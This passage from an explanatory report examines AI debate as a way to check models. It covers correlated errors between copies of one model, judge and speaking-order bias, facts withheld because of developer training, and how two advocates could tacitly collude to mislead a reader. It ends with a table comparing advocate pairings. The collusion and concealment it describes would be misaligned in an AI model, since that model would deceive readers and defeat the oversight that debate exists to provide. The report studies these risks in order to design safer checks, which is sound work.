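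Researchers could estimate *p* and ρ by planting known flaws in a written case, having several models argue against it, and recording which flaws each model raised. They could then run full debates, some between two copies of one model and others between equally skilled models from different developers, and compare how often human readers reached the right answer.

### When a model argues one side better

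Two copies of the same model start with the same opinion, and may argue for it better than against it. In their 2025 study of moral and other subjective questions, Carro and colleagues had four models debate one another before an AI judge. All four were more persuasive when they defended the view they already held.

The researchers then gave GPT-5 pairs of arguments that the same model had written for opposite sides, without revealing which side the model believed. GPT-5 tended to rate the arguments against the model's own view as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Carro and colleagues suggest that models may argue more elaborately for views they do not hold, as people often do when they lie, but they are unsure whether the comparison applies to AI.

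The AI judge's own opinions may be a simpler explanation, since it usually picked the same side of a question whoever was arguing. If the judge tended to agree with the models, they would win more often when defending their own view, even if they argued it no better. Human readers might not share the judge's opinions, so the study is weak evidence that they would see the same imbalance. The study also always paired different models, and its questions had no correct answers.

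If copies do argue their own view better, readers will get the stronger case for the truth when the model is right about masks, and the stronger case for its mistake when it is wrong. When it is wrong, the copy that should correct the mistake will be arguing against its own view. Swapping the sides can reveal that one of two different models is stronger, but it reveals nothing about copies, because the same model argues both sides either way.

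Speaking order can bias the debate further. When the advocates spoke in turn, the second speaker won significantly more than half the debates in five of the six pairings of models. It had read its opponent's latest argument before replying, and its opponent could not answer its last turn. Having both advocates write at the same time removes this advantage, but one text still has to appear first on the screen, so a service should also randomise which one does.

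### Facts that neither side raises

Suppose a school asks two AI advocates whether to buy an AI tutor from the company that built them both. One argues that the tutor raises marks, and the other that it costs too much. The company is also facing a complaint about how it handles children's data, and it has trained its models not to discuss legal disputes. The advocate arguing against the tutor could win by mentioning the complaint, but neither advocate is free to mention it. The economic argument that rivals will reveal everything fails here because it assumes that whoever gains from a fact knows it and is free to say it.

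Other omissions happen without such a rule. Neither copy will know about anything that happened after its training ended, unless it can search for it. If the school is choosing between two tutors, neither advocate gains by saying that nobody has tested either tutor properly.

Readers are unlikely to notice when both advocates miss the same point. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that omissions were the hardest kind of flaw for both people and AI models to detect in a chain of reasoning. Unlike a contradiction or an invented fact, an omission leaves nothing in the text for the reader to point to.

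Giving both advocates reliable documents should help with gaps in their knowledge. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, altered numbers and names in true statements and asked three small models from different developers whether the statements were correct. The models' misses had a correlation of about 0.4. When the models could read a trusted source, the three never all missed the same altered statement, and the correlation fell almost to zero. On scientific claims it fell less, to between 0.11 and 0.25. The altered statements were easy cases because they directly contradicted the source. Someone also still has to choose the documents.

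Documents will not help if training keeps an advocate from using them. Outside testers could check for this by running debates in which the best argument relies on a fact that embarrasses the developer, then running similar debates about a rival company. If the advocates use such facts only against the rival, readers should not rely on these advocates for questions about their own developer.

### When two advocates might collude

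The advocates could also help each other mislead the reader. The zero-sum rules of the 2018 game discourage this. If the winner scores +1 and the loser −1, Bob can only hurt his own score by ignoring a flaw in Alice's case. Taking turns to win does not help them either, since evenly matched advocates would each win about half the time anyway.

This protection depends on several conditions:

- The two scores must always add up to the same total. A bonus to both sides for a short or polite debate gives them something to gain together. So does a penalty for long reasoning, because both can save effort by not attacking very hard.
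- Training must reward each advocate for its own result. If a developer credited the shared model with the sum of both scores, the sum would be zero whatever the copies said, and the model would have no reason to expose anything.
- The advocates must not care about anything outside the game. Suppose both copies value the reader's believing Alice's claim at 3 points. Bob then gets 2 by staying silent (−1 + 3) and only 1 by exposing her.
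- Bob must be able to find the flaw. If he cannot, the debate will look the same to the reader as if he had agreed to stay silent.

Two copies of a model are more likely to share a goal outside the debate, because they learned the same values in training. They could pursue it without exchanging messages, since each could predict what the other would leave out. The zero-sum argument also has little bearing on a public service that only instructs an existing assistant to argue each side, because no score depends on the debate. Such a service relies on both copies to follow their instructions.

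### Using models from different developers

Advocates built by different developers are less likely to share an outside goal or a rule about what not to say, although both might avoid facts that embarrass the whole AI industry. They can also hold different opinions, and a service could then assign each model the side it already believes.

The table uses the formula to compare the options. It assumes that a strong model misses 20% of flaws and a weaker one misses 40%, and its correlations come from the jury studies, so it illustrates the tradeoff but does not predict what real advocates would do. For models with different miss rates, the formula becomes *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

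| Advocate and opponent | ρ | Both miss a flaw | Opponent misses an honest mistake | Opponent misses a deliberate trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of a strong model | 0.97 | 20% | 98% | 1% |
| Two copies of a strong model | 0.70 | 15% | 76% | 6% |
| Two strong models from different developers | 0.56 | 13% | 65% | 9% |
| Strong advocate, weaker opponent | 0.07 | 9% | 47% | 38% |
| Weaker advocate, strong opponent | 0.07 | 9% | 23% | 18% |

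Two equally strong models from different developers look like the best pair of advocates. They catch modestly more honest mistakes than two copies of the same model do, and lose little protection against deception. A weaker partner is more independent, but it would miss far more of a strong model's lies.

Tests of real models support the worry about weaker partners. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tested how well models check difficult mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest of three checkers and could not identify errors in the stronger models' work. Song's cheapest outside reviewer did no better than another review by the original model. Even leading models can be badly matched as debaters. In the study by Carro and colleagues, when both sides wrote at the same time, OpenAI's o3 won 61% of its debates against Claude Sonnet 4 and 80% against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

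A service could keep two copies of the same model as advocates, so that they are equally matched, and add a critic from another developer for independence. The critic would read the finished debate and name the most important thing that both sides left out or wrongly accepted. It would not need to argue as well as the advocates, because it would not be competing with them. It could still raise a false objection, so the advocates would need a chance to reply, and the reader would have two or three more short messages to read.
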